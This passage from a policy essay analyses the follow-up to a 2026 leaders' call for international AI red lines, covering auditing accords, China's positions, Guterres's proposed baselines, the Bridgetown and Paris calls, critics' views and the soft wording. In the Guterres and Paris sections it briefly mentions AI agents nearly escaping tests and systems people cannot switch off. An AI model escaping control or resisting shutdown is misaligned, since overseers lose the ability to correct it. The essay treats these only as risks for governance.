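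The accord is more precise than the leaders' call in that it names companies and dates, so in January anyone will be able to ask whether Meta has hired an auditor. But the companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so the first auditors may start work without knowing what to check. Auditing internal controls also differs from testing a model. An auditor might confirm that a company ran all the tests in its own procedure without judging whether the procedure was strict enough or the model was safe to release.

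The accord therefore overlaps with the leaders' first request, under which outsiders would also examine companies' safety work. Trump and the signatories disagree mainly about who should be in charge. He could reject international control and still accept outside checks that his own government arranges.

The accord's vocabulary creates a separate problem for drafters. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a narrower class of AI, as does the Sanders and Casar bill, but the Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI. An executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to adopt the term but did not change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in "What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'..." (November 2026). Under the administration's usage, a ban on super intelligence would cover a spam filter. Legislators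 can avoid this confusion by defining the term in a bill, but a one-page declaration usually has no definitions.

### China's terms

China's official texts contain much of what the leaders asked for. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, published almost three years earlier in October 2023, says that developers should keep AI under human control at all times and calls for testing and assessment according to the level of risk. It also supports discussions within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI, which is very close to the leaders' call to "explore creating an international institution".

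Chinese officials kept to similar themes in 2026, with phrases such as "bottom line of security" and "loss of control", but still set no test or penalty.

Chinese officials also use "red line" in domestic policy, sometimes with a number attached. The best-known example is the national minimum for farmland, 1.8 billion mu, or about 120 million hectares. Local officials can be punished for letting farmland fall below their share of it. So the term would probably not put Beijing off, and a Chinese reader might expect a red line to be stricter than the ones many Western campaigners propose.

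The 2023 initiative also contains demands that the leaders' call does not meet. The initiative opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and the use of technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt supply chains. This language is plainly aimed at American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The Netherlands, which restricts exports of chipmaking machines to China, was among the first to sign the leaders' call. The call mentions fair access to AI's benefits but not export controls, so China would have gained little by signing.

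China also has its own institution to promote. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing wanted to base in Shanghai. This gives China a reason not to endorse a rival plan, even one written in familiar language.

### Baselines, guardrails and computing power

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had listed red lines among his priorities in Geneva in July, but his reported speeches that autumn used other terms. On 16 September he asked for "guardrails" and for a shared understanding of when more powerful systems "may require stronger safeguards", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, which is a fair criticism of a company that stops alone while its rivals continue.

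At the General Assembly a week later, Guterres proposed a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework with independent oversight. In November he told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, Xinhua reported.

A baseline sets the minimum that developers must do, whereas a red line sets a limit they must not cross. A company could meet a baseline that requires it to test its models and protect them from theft, and still build a model of any ability. A red line on cyberattacks would forbid some models however carefully the company tested them. This makes baselines easier for governments to accept, and poorer countries may like them because a baseline can also cover what rich countries owe them. But "risk management" assumes that someone can manage the risk, and the scientists in Beijing drew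 up their red lines for cases where perhaps nobody could.

Guterres used firmer language for weapons than for frontier AI. In the same speech, he repeated his demand for negotiations on a "legally binding instrument" covering lethal autonomous weapons, Xinhua reported. For frontier AI, he asked for a "framework", which could be a treaty or a voluntary document.

At the close of a Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres said member states should develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to hold them to that deadline. He also wanted countries to share information about near misses, which the leaders' call leaves out. Other developers can learn as much from an agent that almost escapes from a test as from one that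 succeeds, and near misses are probably more common.

The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Despite the document's title, Xinhua highlights its request that governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations invest more in building AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. That sounds like the Norwegian and Finnish call, though Xinhua doesn't name it.

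This is a reasonable order of priorities for a country with few AI chips, which cannot judge whether a foreign model is safe without its own experts and computers. The promise in the leaders' call to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries" reflects the same concern. That clause may have helped persuade Kenya and South Africa to sign, and it required no immediate sacrifice from the richer signatories.

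### Welcome, but too weak

Some of the people the call was meant to restrain supported it. On 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). These requests are close to the leaders' own, which suggests that the call asked for little that leading companies would resist, although the executives may also have wanted rules that bind their rivals.

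Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on dangers from AI, called that week's appeals "welcome" and the groundswell "inspiring". But he wanted every country to license AI systems before companies develop and release them, and to make executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm. He also wanted recursive self-improvement halted and companies barred from markets if they could not meet basic safety requirements.

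Two Norwegian academics were blunter. In *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026), Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, said the call contained no treaty, obligation or possibility of sanctions, and described it as a promise to want to make rules. Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder, said Støre's signature does not control what an American company develops. He accepted that such appeals may help in the long run but thought Europe should also put more effort into innovation.

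Norway's government did not really dispute this. When asked what an appeal changes, digitalisation minister Torgeir Micaelsen told NRK that Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political tool available, because a few companies in a few countries control the research frontier (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen). Støre conceded that international control could not succeed without the United States and China.

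### From New York to Paris

The most substantial follow-up came from France, which had not signed in September. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought governments, researchers and companies together to adopt the Paris Call. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the leaders' call and the Seoul commitments among the efforts that "laid the groundwork". The Prime Minister of Canada also published the text, as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Teige's *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026) reports that Stubb joined the meeting by video. The participants pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents.

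In September the leaders only called on others to act, but in Paris the participants wrote "we commit". Their first commitment is to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The standards still have to be written, so a developer cannot yet pass or fail them.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the call and promised mechanisms for shutting systems down. This promise addresses one of the Global Call's example red lines, on systems that people cannot switch off. However, CeSIA, one of the groups behind the Global Call, complained that the Paris text was too weak.

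Norway has since continued this work with smaller groups of countries. On 12 November Micaelsen and his British counterpart signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026). The two countries will explore how their AI institutes can work more closely on testing, which could give Norway some of the expertise that the leaders' call wanted for every region. The statement doesn't mention the call. It calls the two governments "Participants" and expressly creates no legal rights or obligations. Norway will also make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

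By early December 2026, none of this had produced the international institution or a capability threshold for it to watch.

### What the wording explains

The soft wording probably explains why 22 leaders with very different interests signed so quickly. In 2023, Germany had opposed binding rules for the models underlying AI products, and Türkiye had resisted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons only weeks before the call. Both could accept a text that asked UN members to "explore" something. An obligation to keep untested models off their markets would have required legal review, cabinet discussion and, in some countries, a vote.

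The wording explains much less about why some governments did not join. Trump rejected international control in principle, so an even softer verb is unlikely to have persuaded him. China had already endorsed similar ideas in its own words. Strong language was evidently not the obstacle for France, which joined a somewhat firmer text seven weeks later, when its president was the host. France may have had doubts about a new UN institution, and Macron had told the General Assembly that the country intended to take part in the race to build frontier models. Leaders also tend to prefer initiatives named after their own capitals. Stanciuc reported that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker his own global agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency.

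Politics does not fully excuse the signatories, though. They couldn't bind the United States or China, but they could have committed their own governments to something without either country's signature. The EU and 12 other countries buy a great deal of AI, and the Netherlands makes machines that the most advanced chip factories depend on. The leaders could have written, "From 1 January 2028, our governments will not buy a frontier AI model unless an independent evaluator has tested it and published the result."

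They may have feared losing access to the best models or facing American trade retaliation. Five days may also have been too little time to clear such a promise with finance ministries. But those ministries have now had more than two months, and the call is still open for signature in its original wording.
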